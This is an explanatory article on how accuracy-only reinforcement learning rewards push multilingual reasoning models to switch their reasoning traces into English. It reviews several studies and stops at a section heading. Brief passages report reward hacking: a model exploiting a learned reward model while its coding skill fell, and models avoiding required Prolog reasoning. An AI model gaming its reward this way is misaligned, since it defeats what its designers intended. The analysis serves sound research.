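# Accuracy-only rewards and the drift toward English in reasoning models

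## What does an accuracy-only reward pay for, and what does it leave out?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a question, a program checks the final answer against a known one, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. After this training, several models reasoned in English when given questions in other languages, and answered more of those questions correctly than before. Users who do not read English can then no longer follow the working. The case is also relevant to a wider problem in AI safety, because the training raised accuracy, which the reward measured, but did not keep the reasoning in the language of the question, which many designers wanted.

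*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a response from one of the models trained for the paper. The model was asked in Japanese how many flowers are in a vase that holds four roses and seven more dahlias than roses. It answered entirely in English. It added four and seven to get 11, then added the four roses to get the correct total of 15, but it changed the dahlias to daisies. A program that compares only the final number with the answer key gives this response full marks, as it would a flawless solution in Japanese. Neither the wrong flower nor the switch to English lowers the score, though someone who reads only Japanese could follow little of the response beyond the numerals.

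### How the training works

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a response, software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield different responses. A reasoning model's response consists of a reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text (also called the chain of thought), and a final answer. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

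The method at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). *Tulu 3* kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced its learned reward model with a function that checks whether the answer is correct.

In each round, the software picks some questions and samples several rollouts for each. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That made 512 responses per step, each of up to 32,768 tokens in the earlier part of the run. A program then extracts the final answer from each response. In *Think Natively*, for instance, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) take the contents of the last typeset box, which mathematicians use to frame a result. A rule-based checker compares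 the extracted answer with the known one, and the response gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The update then changes the model's parameters so that rewarded solutions become more likely and incorrect ones less so, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes the method. The next round starts from the updated model. The same loop works for computer code, where the program must pass a set of tests, and for formal proofs, which a proof checker verifies.

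### The missing variable

Let $q$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning trace, $a$ the extracted answer and $a^*$ the known one. The accuracy-only reward is

$$
R(q, z, a) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a^* \\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The trace $z$ appears on the left, as part of the response, but not on the right. Park and colleagues show two rollouts from a training run where this matters. The question, in Korean, is about a boy called Vigo and his brother. When the brother was two, Vigo's age was ten years more than twice his brother's. The brother is now ten, and the model has to add up their present ages. One rollout works through the problem in Korean and the other in English, and both arrive at 32 and receive the full reward.

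What holds for single responses holds on average. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward of a model $\pi$ as the probability that it gives the right answer, averaged over questions, where that probability is

$$
\pi(a^* \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a^* \mid q, z)\,\pi(z \mid q).
$$

The sum covers every trace the model could write, in any language or none. Each term is the probability of writing the trace times the probability of reaching the right answer from it. Two models whose traces have nothing in common get the same expected reward if they are right equally often, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that RLVR places no optimisation pressure on the trace. They are correct that the reward does not favour any form of trace for its own sake. But training can still favour a form indirectly, through the factor $\pi(a^* \mid q, z)$, because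 some traces lead to the right answer more often than others and training makes those traces more likely. If the more successful traces happen to be in English, training also makes English more likely, along with whatever made those traces succeed.

Developers often add a small reward for format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for placing its reasoning between a pair of markers, though in its case this reward had the same weight as the one for accuracy. The markers let a program find where the trace begins and ends, but the reward puts no condition on the text between them.

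### From reward to update

Most of the experiments on language drift use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to the then standard method. The older algorithm trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the other rollouts for the same question as the yardstick. Write $\mu$ for the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A rollout $i$ that earns the reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

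$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.
$$

Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are correct, each correct rollout gets about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the question contributes nothing to that round's learning from reward. Some researchers have proposed removing the division by the standard deviation, because it inflates the weight of questions where nearly all rollouts have the same result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that this change also gives less weight to the rare success on a hard question, which may be valuable to learn from.

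The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can improve the objective by changing any probability. The standard form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which *FIPO* (2026) describes as uniform credit "regardless of its individual contribution to the final outcome". The signal therefore does not distinguish the step that solved the problem from the language around it. If the rollout in the vase example had had a positive advantage, the update would have raised the probability of "daisies" and every other English word in it, along with the addition that produced 15.

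One optional term in GRPO can affect the language of the trace. Many versions subtract a penalty equal to a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and a reference copy, usually the model from the start of this training stage. KL divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart, so the penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the reference. A model that began by answering Japanese questions in Japanese would therefore incur some penalty for switching to another language.

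The strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model varies a great deal. Shao and colleagues set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.04. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference point also changed during training. Zhang and colleagues set the weight to 0.0, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the term out of the objective. Even a strong penalty would preserve only the habits that the model already had. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested the base models for their work on Greek, they found that none of 1,000 reasoning traces were in Greek, even when the questions were. Penalizing departures from such a starting point would discourage the model from reasoning in Greek.

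### Why designers choose it

The main alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human or machine comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It can score responses that have no answer key, such as essays or advice, but it takes work to build. DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses to train its reward model for helpfulness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), the advantage of verifiable rewards is that they avoid both this data collection and the subjectivity of people's preferences.

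A model in training can also learn to exploit flaws in a learned judge. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks for this reason, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, includes a graph of one such failure. Over several hundred steps of training against the helpfulness model, the reward kept climbing while the model's performance on programming-contest problems fell. An answer key is much harder to exploit because it only checks whether the number in the box is correct.

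DeepSeek had another reason for leaving the reasoning trace out of the reward. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back, and they wanted to see how it would reason without them. During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it began checking its work and backtracking, which nobody had taught it to do. The traces also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. At least in this prominent case, then, developers left the trace out of the reward deliberately, and doing so had a real benefit.

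A robust answer check can still give a false sense of safety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says RLVR can fail only when the model finds solutions that pass verification without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests of computer code. The vase response passes verification and is correct, so if it is a failure, it is one that this account leaves out.

### What a designer might want besides a right answer

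Beyond accuracy, the simplest thing users want is an answer in their own language. This rarely matters in arithmetic, because nearly everyone can read the same numerals, but the answer to a medical or legal question consists of sentences. A model can reason entirely in English and still give users an answer in their language by translating its conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that no Greek benchmark can currently distinguish such a model from one that reasons in Greek.

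A designer may also want the trace in the user's language. Students who ask for help with a problem need the working more than the result. For the Greek models, Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the harm as a correct answer with reasoning that the user cannot read, audit or correct. "The user's language" could mean the reader's own language or the prompt language, which is the language of the question. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) presents CAT-Thinking, a model that writes its whole trace in Japanese on every benchmark tested, even where the instructions are entirely in English. That is right for a Japanese reader with an English problem, but it would break a rule that the trace must match the question's language. Most experiments on drift use the prompt language as a stand-in for the reader's.

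People may also want a reasoning trace that can be checked by someone other than the user. An English trace may suit an English-speaking engineer who monitors the system, but a user who doesn't read English can't check it. Writing the trace fluently in the user's language lets more people check it. But even a trace in good Japanese can contain a false step or omit whatever actually produced the answer, so checking it may not reveal how the model got there.

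Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward designers write down and the behaviour they want. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. An accuracy-only reward is misspecified if the designer also wants the model to write its working in Japanese, but not if the designer wants only correct numerical answers. Whether the resulting drift toward English also counts as specification gaming is disputed.

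Accuracy-only rewards have had a similar effect on models trained to reason in a programming language. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes experiments meant to make models reason in Prolog, a language built on formal logic, so that people could audit the steps. Rewarding only the result of running the code produced the highest accuracy, but the models reasoned in ordinary prose and added a minimal amount of Prolog to deliver the result. When the reward also covered the structure of the code, up to 92.5% of the programs had a valid structure, but accuracy dropped to between 62% and 74%. The paper classes the reasoning in prose as reward hacking because the designers wanted symbolic reasoning as well as a right answer, but rewarded only the answer.

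### Measuring the language of a trace

Studies measure "language consistency" in different ways. Zhang and colleagues define it as the share of responses in which both the trace and the answer pass a language check. They run a language detector on each part separately, and a part passes only if the detector finds the question's language and no other.

Park and colleagues remove the mathematical notation, split the remaining text into words and assign each word to a language by its script (Hangul for Korean, Cyrillic for Ukrainian, Latin for English). Their target-language word ratio is the share of words in the script of the prompt language. DeepSeek also uses a proportion of words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use letters, and count a trace as Greek when at least 90% of its Greek and Latin letters are Greek.

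A word-count ratio and a strict whole-response test can give different results for the same text. In one of Park and colleagues' Korean examples, the response to a problem about the profit from a lemon tree has Korean sentences under English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Annual Revenue". The ratio measures how much of the response is English, while the strict test can only pass or fail the whole response, and a few English headings may be enough to fail it.

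Counting scripts cannot distinguish French from English. It suits the five languages that Park and colleagues chose (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian), but Zhang and colleagues needed a detector because they trained on French and Portuguese, among others. Japanese and Chinese are also hard to separate by script because they share characters. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), when one model was instructed to think in Japanese, a detector classified most of its traces as Chinese, and a human check confirmed the classifications. A script count that accepted any Chinese character as Japanese would have overstated the amount of Japanese. The example also shows that a model that leaves the prompt language does not always switch to English.

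Neither accuracy nor consistency alone measures how often a user gets both. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a joint score, the share of responses that are correct and entirely in the prompt language. On a benchmark of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 73% in Japanese and 71% in Thai. Its joint score was 66% in Japanese but only 22% in Thai, because most of its responses to the Thai questions were not entirely in Thai. Zhang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on accuracy alone. It averaged 50% accuracy across the five languages of its training questions, but its joint score was zero in each of them.

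## What happened when models were trained on accuracy alone?

The joint scores of zero come from Naive-RL, a training run in which Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with the accuracy reward alone. Their own method, M-Thinker, rewards language as well as accuracy. They ran Naive-RL on the same models only to find out what the extra rewards achieved.

### No responses left in the prompt language

Zhang and colleagues worked with two small versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training models from the Chinese Qwen family to imitate responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Both reason better in English and Chinese than in other languages.

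Zhang and colleagues took a public set of about 76,000 English mathematics problems and had another DeepSeek model translate them into Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The model then tried each translated problem eight times, and they kept a problem only if some, but not all, of the responses were both correct and entirely in the prompt language. They drew 3,000 training questions per language from the problems that remained. So the model had already shown that it could earn the full reward on every training question without leaving the prompt language.

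Each model was tested four times on the benchmark of 374 problems in ten languages. The table shows average percentages. Accuracy covers all ten languages, while the other two columns cover only the five languages used in the training questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Language consistency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, as released | 37.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1.5B, after cold start | 23.5 | 23.7 | 7.4 |
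| 1.5B, after Naive-RL | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, as released | 58.6 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 7B, after cold start | 56.2 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| 7B, after Naive-RL | 65.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After accuracy-only training, both models scored 0.00% for language consistency in all five languages on the strict whole-response test. The test covered 7,480 responses per model, from four attempts at each of 374 problems in each language.

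Consistency also fell to zero in Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese, although the training included no questions in those languages. The 7B model answered 23% of the Vietnamese questions entirely in Vietnamese before training and none afterwards. Chinese was the exception, with consistency falling from 63% to 55% in the 1.5B model but rising from 71% to 86% in the 7B model.

Mixed-language responses also fail that test, so a score of zero alone does not prove that the models switched to English. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model mostly answers in English, and the accuracy figures are consistent with this. Before training, the 7B model's accuracy ranged from 51% in Thai to 65% in English. Afterwards, it was between 63% and 69% in all ten languages. A model that always reasons in English would produce roughly this pattern, because the question's language would affect only how well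 the model understood the question.

Their explanation is that "responses generated in English can obtain a higher reward score" during training. They present this as an interpretation of the result and did not test it in a separate experiment.

### How much of the drift was new?

As the table shows, both models failed the consistency test on more than 90% of these questions before any reinforcement learning. Naive-RL therefore completed a drift toward English that was already far advanced in the released models.

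But the released models may be the wrong starting point. The M-Thinker method begins with a "cold start", a short round of training in which the model imitates about 20,000 correct responses in the five languages. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether Naive-RL began before or after this stage. For the 1.5B model, their appendix lists the results of repeating the M-Thinker training with different components removed. The version without the two added rewards has the same scores as Naive-RL, to two decimal places, in all ten languages and on all three measures, so the two are almost certainly the same run. That run presumably included the cold start, because removing the cold start is a separate entry in the list.

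If so, the 1.5B model began accuracy-only training with a stronger tendency to answer in the question's language than the released version had. After the cold start, it answered 50% of French questions and 54% of Portuguese questions entirely in the language asked, and accuracy-only training reduced both figures to zero. The Japanese and Korean figures were only 2% and 0% to begin with. The cold start had also cut the model's average accuracy from 37.3% to 23.5%, so part of the later rise to 50.0% was recovery.

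Zhang and colleagues also tested every fifth checkpoint between steps 320 and 435 to find the best one. Picking the best of about two dozen checkpoints can slightly inflate an accuracy score, but it could hardly produce a consistency of exactly zero in eight languages.

### Models that began in the prompt language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* shows the beginning of a drift more clearly, because its models mostly wrote in the language of the question at first. Park and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B, which was trained mostly on English, and two models with more multilingual training, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They translated GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then trained each model on each language with GRPO, for a total of fifteen runs. Before training, between 76% and 99%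 of the words in the models' responses were in the script of the prompt language.

The table shows ten of the fifteen runs, tested on translated GSM8K problems. All figures are percentages after training, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in the prompt language | English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | Chinese | 59.8 (+34.3) | 0.3 (−75.5) | 80.8 (+73.7) |
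| OLMo2 | Japanese | 52.6 (+45.4) | 2.3 (−83.9) | 97.0 (+80.1) |
| OLMo2 | Korean | 46.5 (+39.9) | 14.3 (−79.4) | 83.5 (+78.3) |
| OLMo2 | Thai | 29.7 (+27.2) | 1.4 (−80.3) | 90.5 (+81.0) |
| OLMo2 | Ukrainian | 45.2 (+37.8) | 0.3 (−75.5) | 85.3 (+79.3) |
| Llama | Ukrainian | 70.9 (+17.1) | 0.3 (−82.6) | 96.8 (+80.8) |
| Llama | Thai | 74.6 (+16.3) | 84.1 (−10.1) | 16.6 (+10.5) |
| Qwen | Thai | 68.3 (+31.7) | 8.3 (−78.9) | 89.9 (+80.5) |
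| Qwen | Ukrainian | 39.7 (+4.9) | 99.3 (+0.5) | 0.5 (−0.2) |
| Qwen | Chinese | 63.4 (+1.3) | 92.9 (+0.6) | 7.0 (−0.9) |

Park and colleagues call the pattern in the Llama Ukrainian run cross-lingual collapse, meaning that the reasoning trace reverts to the main language of the model's pre-training while accuracy rises. By that definition, seven of the fifteen runs collapsed: all five OLMo2 runs, the Llama run in Ukrainian and the Qwen run in Thai. These seven finished with 14% or less of their words in the prompt language. In the other eight, that share mostly held steady and finished at 82% or higher.

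(The paper is not quite consistent about its best-known figure. A second table, in the appendix, gives Llama's loss of Ukrainian words as 97.6 points instead of 82.6. The smaller number is more plausible, because the model's responses were already about 16% English before training.)

The runs that collapsed also gained the most accuracy. Those seven each improved by at least 17.1 points, with an average of about 33, while the other eight improved by at most 16.3, with an average of about 8. Some of that difference is due to OLMo2, which had a lot of room to improve because it started with only 2.5% of the Thai problems right. A model could also improve a lot without switching languages. Llama's Thai run reached 74.6%, the highest accuracy of all fifteen, with 84% of its words still in Thai.

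Qwen's results suggest that training doesn't always find the way of reasoning that scores best. Before training, Qwen solved between 35% and 39% of the problems in Thai, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian. The Thai run switched to English and reached 68%. The other three kept to the prompt language and finished between 40% and 43%. If English would have helped with Korean or Ukrainian questions about as much as it helped with Thai ones, those runs finished some 25 points below what the model could have scored. Park and colleagues later got a Korean run to switch by adding harder problems.

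### An abrupt change

Park and colleagues plotted the Llama Ukrainian run step by step, using rollouts sampled during training. For roughly the first hundred steps, the traces were mostly Ukrainian. Between steps 100 and 250, the share of Ukrainian words fell sharply and the traces became mostly English. Accuracy on the Ukrainian test problems rose steeply over the same 150 steps. In two example responses from the paper, the model reasons in Ukrainian and gets the answer wrong at step 100, then reasons in English and gets it right at step 200.

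One pair of responses is weak evidence, since the researchers chose it. The shared timing is better evidence that the language change produced much of the accuracy gain, because if the model were only getting better at arithmetic, we wouldn't expect it to improve most in the steps when it changed language. Timing alone can't rule out a common cause, but a second Ukrainian run supports the same conclusion, because accuracy rose less when an added reward kept the model in Ukrainian.

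More direct evidence comes from a larger OLMo2 model, with 7 billion parameters, which Park and colleagues trained on the Chinese problems. They tested it on the same problems in English and Chinese, before and after training. Before training, it solved 46.4% of them in both languages and another 35.8% only in English. Afterwards, those figures were 79.7% and 9.9%. The share it solved only in Chinese hardly changed, from 3.1% to 3.6%. Most of the model's gain therefore came from solving problems in Chinese that it could already solve in English. By then, 0.3% of the words in its responses to the Chinese questions were Chinese. Park and colleagues conclude that the model was using its English reasoning to answer Chinese questions and had not become better at reasoning in Chinese.

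### Is the drift universal?

In their discussion, Park and colleagues sum up their main result as "Universal Drift". They write that GRPO pushes all models toward the dominant language of pre-training, and that how far depends on how much text exists in the language of the question. They describe the drift as minimal in Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean, and catastrophic in Thai and Ukrainian.

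The paper's table supports only part of this. OLMo2 collapsed in Chinese and Japanese as thoroughly as in Thai. Llama's losses do follow the predicted order, with 0.6 points in Japanese, 1.4 in Chinese, 8.1 in Korean, 10.1 in Thai and 82.6 in Ukrainian. But Thai and Ukrainian are supposed to be in the same group, and Llama's loss in Thai is far closer to its loss in Korean. Qwen, unlike Llama, kept its Ukrainian and lost its Thai. The share of words in the prompt language even rose slightly in Qwen's Chinese and Ukrainian runs.

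The summary fits the results a little better on MATH500, a harder set of problems that Park and colleagues also tested. Qwen's share of Ukrainian words fell by 9.8 points there, although 83% of its words were still Ukrainian. The paper's results section is more careful than its discussion and describes the drift in Thai and Ukrainian as inconsistent across models. Across the fifteen runs, each of the three models collapsed in at least one language, and the language depended on the model.

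The accuracy a model starts with does not predict the outcome either. Llama kept reasoning in Korean, its weakest language, where it solved 47% of the problems before training, but its Ukrainian reasoning collapsed from a starting accuracy of 54%. The amount of English a model already writes before training may be a better predictor. Starting shares of English can be calculated by subtracting the changes from the final figures. For both multilingual models, the run that collapsed began with the most English, at 16% of words for Llama in Ukrainian and 9% for Qwen in Thai. Two cases are limited evidence, and OLMo2 collapsed in Korean from a start of only 5%, but the pattern is plausible because training can only reinforce English reasoning that appears in the rollouts.

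A much broader set of experiments gives further reason to doubt any universal rule. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on questions in eleven languages. Every run included a reward for the language of the trace, so this was not a test of accuracy-only training. But they found that the effects of GRPO vary so much by model and language that conclusions from a single model can mislead. In one set of runs, they gave a bonus for correct responses that reasoned in English. Two of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base and gemma-3-1b-it, still reasoned in the language of the question for a few languages. A reward that favors English only indirectly can also fail to make a model switch.

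Partial drift may also occur. *LANG* (2026) includes a run of plain GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy on a multilingual mathematics benchmark rose by a relative 9.0%, and language consistency was 16.5% lower than with a prompting method that restates the question in the user's language at the start of the trace. Consistency stayed well above zero, but the comparison is with a method designed to raise it, so the figure doesn't show how far the training itself moved the model.

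### Larger models and other subjects

Most of these models are small, so Park and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to see whether size mattered. The 7B OLMo2 collapsed in both languages they tried. In Korean, its accuracy rose by 58 points to 71%, while Korean words fell from 82% of its output to 0.2%. The 8B Llama did not collapse. Its accuracy rose by about 8 points in each language, and it finished with 92% Korean words in the Korean run and 91% Chinese words, up 7 points, in the Chinese run.

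Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the collapse persists at larger scales and depends strongly on the model. They are right about OLMo2. For Llama, the appendix has no Ukrainian run with the larger model, which would have been the most informative case. The smaller Llama had collapsed in Ukrainian, but it had also kept its Chinese and most of its Korean. Even 8 billion parameters is far below the size of the leading commercial systems, so these results don't establish what accuracy-only training would do to them.

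They also ran a small experiment that connects their work with that of Zhang and colleagues. They further trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, of the kind used for Naive-RL, on the Korean GSM8K problems. They hoped this would encourage Korean reasoning, but the share of Korean words dropped steeply.

Nearly all the training questions in both studies are mathematical. To test whether the drift extends beyond mathematics, Park and colleagues gave three versions of Qwen the Korean part of Global MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The version trained on ordinary GSM8K problems scored 31.5% and wrote 72% of its words in Korean. The version that had collapsed after training on harder mathematics scored 33.4% and wrote 23% in Korean. The third, trained with an added language reward, scored 31.0% and wrote 75% in Korean.

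Park and colleagues infer from this that the pressure to revert to English is a "domain-general effect", but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. All three versions were trained on mathematics problems, so the test shows that a model that learned to reason in English on mathematics carries the habit over to other subjects. Testing whether accuracy-only training on general knowledge also creates the habit would require a training run on general-knowledge questions. The gain in accuracy is also small, at 1.9 points on a test where guessing among four options would score about 25%.

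Machine translation is another limitation. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, scored each translation with an automatic quality measure, redid those below a threshold and checked that every number in the English original survived. But even a good translation of an American word problem keeps its American setting. In the Korean question about the lemon tree, the tree belongs to a man called Carlos, who sells his lemons for dollars. Questions written by Korean teachers might give a model fewer associations with English text, but neither study trained on any.

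The same training run might turn out differently if repeated, because reinforcement learning depends on random sampling. Researchers often repeat a run with different random seeds to measure this variation, but neither paper reports doing so. Zhang and colleagues tested each trained model four times, which reduces the noise in the scores but not in the training. The lack of repeated runs matters little for OLMo2, which collapsed in all seven of its runs across two sizes. It is a bigger problem for the contrast between Llama's Thai and Ukrainian runs, or Qwen's, because each result rests on one run and a different seed might have reversed it.

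### A model trained to stay in the prompt language

Li, Li and colleagues ran the most controlled test in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (September 2026). They began with Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. As released, it reasoned in Chinese and Russian when questions were in those languages, but almost entirely in English when they were in Spanish, French or Arabic. They fine-tuned it on 43,218 worked solutions in English and those five languages. Afterwards, 99.4% of its traces on the non-English questions were in the language requested.

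Then they applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for overly long responses, but no reward or penalty for language. They used PPO, the established method that GRPO simplifies. After 700 steps, the share of traces in the requested language had fallen from 99.4% to 8.7%. The training clearly started this drift, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on GRPO.

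Li and colleagues describe the outcome as a return to English, and for Spanish, French and Arabic the model may only have gone back to what it did before the fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation for Chinese and Russian, because the released model had almost always reasoned in those languages when asked to. An average of 8.7% over five languages means that no single language can have been above 43.5%, so more than half of the traces in each of those two had also moved away from the requested language.

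Unlike in the earlier studies, accuracy did not rise. Averaged over the five languages, it was 61.4% before the reinforcement learning and 60.5% after it, so this run does not meet Park and colleagues' definition of cross-lingual collapse. However, the model finished its responses more often. Before the training, 21.1% of its responses in those languages never reached a proper end, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself, compared with 3.2% in English. Afterwards, the figure for the five languages was 0.3%. Switching to English may have been a quick way to escape the loops, but it was not the only way. A parallel training procedure that started from the same fine-tuned model and included a language term in its reward reduced unfinished responses to 0.5% and reached 60.1% accuracy, with 99.8% of traces in the requested language.

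## Why do English responses earn more reward?

Accuracy-only training can favour English only if English responses pass the checker more often than responses in the question's own language. This difference is the English accuracy gap. To measure it, researchers have to keep the question and its language fixed and vary only the language of the reasoning trace, because GRPO compares rollouts that all start from the same prompt. A model that scores higher on English questions than on Korean ones may just be better at reading English, which wouldn't necessarily help an English rollout score higher than a Korean one when both start from a Korean question.

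English responses could earn more reward because the model reasons better in English, because a fixed length limit leaves room for more reasoning in English, or because the checker fails to recognise some correct answers in other languages.

### Reasoning skill learned in English

Many models are pre-trained on far more English than any other language, and most of the worked solutions that teach them to reason are also in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes the usual expectation as a transfer, in which the model learns to reason mainly from English examples and then has to apply that ability in other languages. One way to measure how much ability is lost in the transfer is to make a model reason in a chosen language and look at its score.

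In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues did this with six open models: four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two Skywork-OR1 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Their benchmark, XReasoning, has 370 questions in each of eleven languages (English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu). The questions are drawn from AIME (an American mathematics competition), GPQA (very hard science questions) and MGSM (grade-school word problems).

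Qi and colleagues first told the models which language to think in, but on the AIME questions, all six models complied less than half the time. They then began the trace with a sentence in the requested language, which in English reads "By request, I will start thinking in English". Because a language model continues the text it is given, this sentence leads the model to continue in that language. Compliance on AIME rose to between 84% and 98%.

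The table shows accuracy, in percent, averaged over the eleven languages. The first figure in each cell is for the instruction alone, and the second is for the inserted sentence.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
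| R1-Distill 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The losses were largest on the hard questions, reaching 15.2 points on AIME, and never exceeded 6.8 points on the grade-school problems. Qi and colleagues write that the drop shrinks as models get larger. On AIME, this holds only for the share of correct answers lost, which was about a third for the two 32B models and between 44% and 52% for the smaller ones. In percentage points, the larger Skywork model lost more than any other model.

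These averages probably understate the gap for the weaker languages, because they include English itself and because the models already followed the instruction some of the time before the intervention, so they had not been reasoning purely in English. A breakdown of the 32B DeepSeek model's AIME results also shows that it was consistently more accurate when it reasoned in English, even on questions in other languages.

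Forcing a model to use a language can also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with its skill in that language. Zhang and colleagues tried a milder method on their 7B model, instructing it to respond in the language of the question. For Japanese questions, the share of responses entirely in Japanese rose from 9% to 30%, while accuracy fell from 53% to 41%. If the switch to Japanese explained the whole loss, nearly two-thirds of the additional Japanese responses would have had to go from right to wrong. More likely, the instruction also hurt responses that still weren't entirely in Japanese, for example by making the model mix languages.

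### Teaching the same solutions in two languages

Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, avoided this problem by training models to reason in different languages from the same material. They started with about 7,200 correct English solutions to grade-school problems. Another model produced two more versions of each solution, one fully translated into Korean, Chinese or German and one that stayed in English except for names and a few key terms. They fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, on each version. The questions were always in Korean, Chinese or German, so only the language of the solutions changed.

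The test set had 125 easy and 125 medium problems per language. Qwen scored higher after training on the English solutions than on the translated ones for easy Korean problems (88.8% against 82.8%), medium Korean problems (35.2% against 25.6%) and medium Chinese problems (44.4% against 35.2%). The largest difference, 15.2 points, was between the mostly English solutions and the fully translated ones on medium Korean problems. After training on the mostly English solutions, the model wrote only 1% of its reasoning on those problems in Korean.

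The effect varied by language and model. German showed no clear difference at either level, and Gemma showed none in any language, although it solved only 10% to 14% of the medium problems, so a difference there would have been hard to detect. Kwon and colleagues also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and a translated English solution may be worse to learn from than one that a Korean speaker wrote from scratch.

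Familiarity with English text does not explain the results by itself either. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen assigned a lower average probability to the mixed Korean-English solutions than to either of the other versions. Yet those solutions produced the best scores on the medium Korean problems.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across languages, forcing an untrained Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its performance by 2.17 points on average. This drop is smaller than most of the losses on XReasoning's harder questions, but the tasks and scoring differ too much to compare the results directly.

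Training seems to narrow the gap. Dobler and colleagues found an average English advantage of only 1.3 to 4.1 points after sustained reinforcement learning, with larger gaps in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. CAT-Thinking, the Japanese-reasoning model from *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, kept up with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but fell behind on Japanese ones. If Japanese were simply a worse language for it to reason in, we would expect the model to fall behind on both. Its developers suspect the training mixture caused this, because most of the questions were in English even though the reasoning traces were in Japanese.

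### Reading the question

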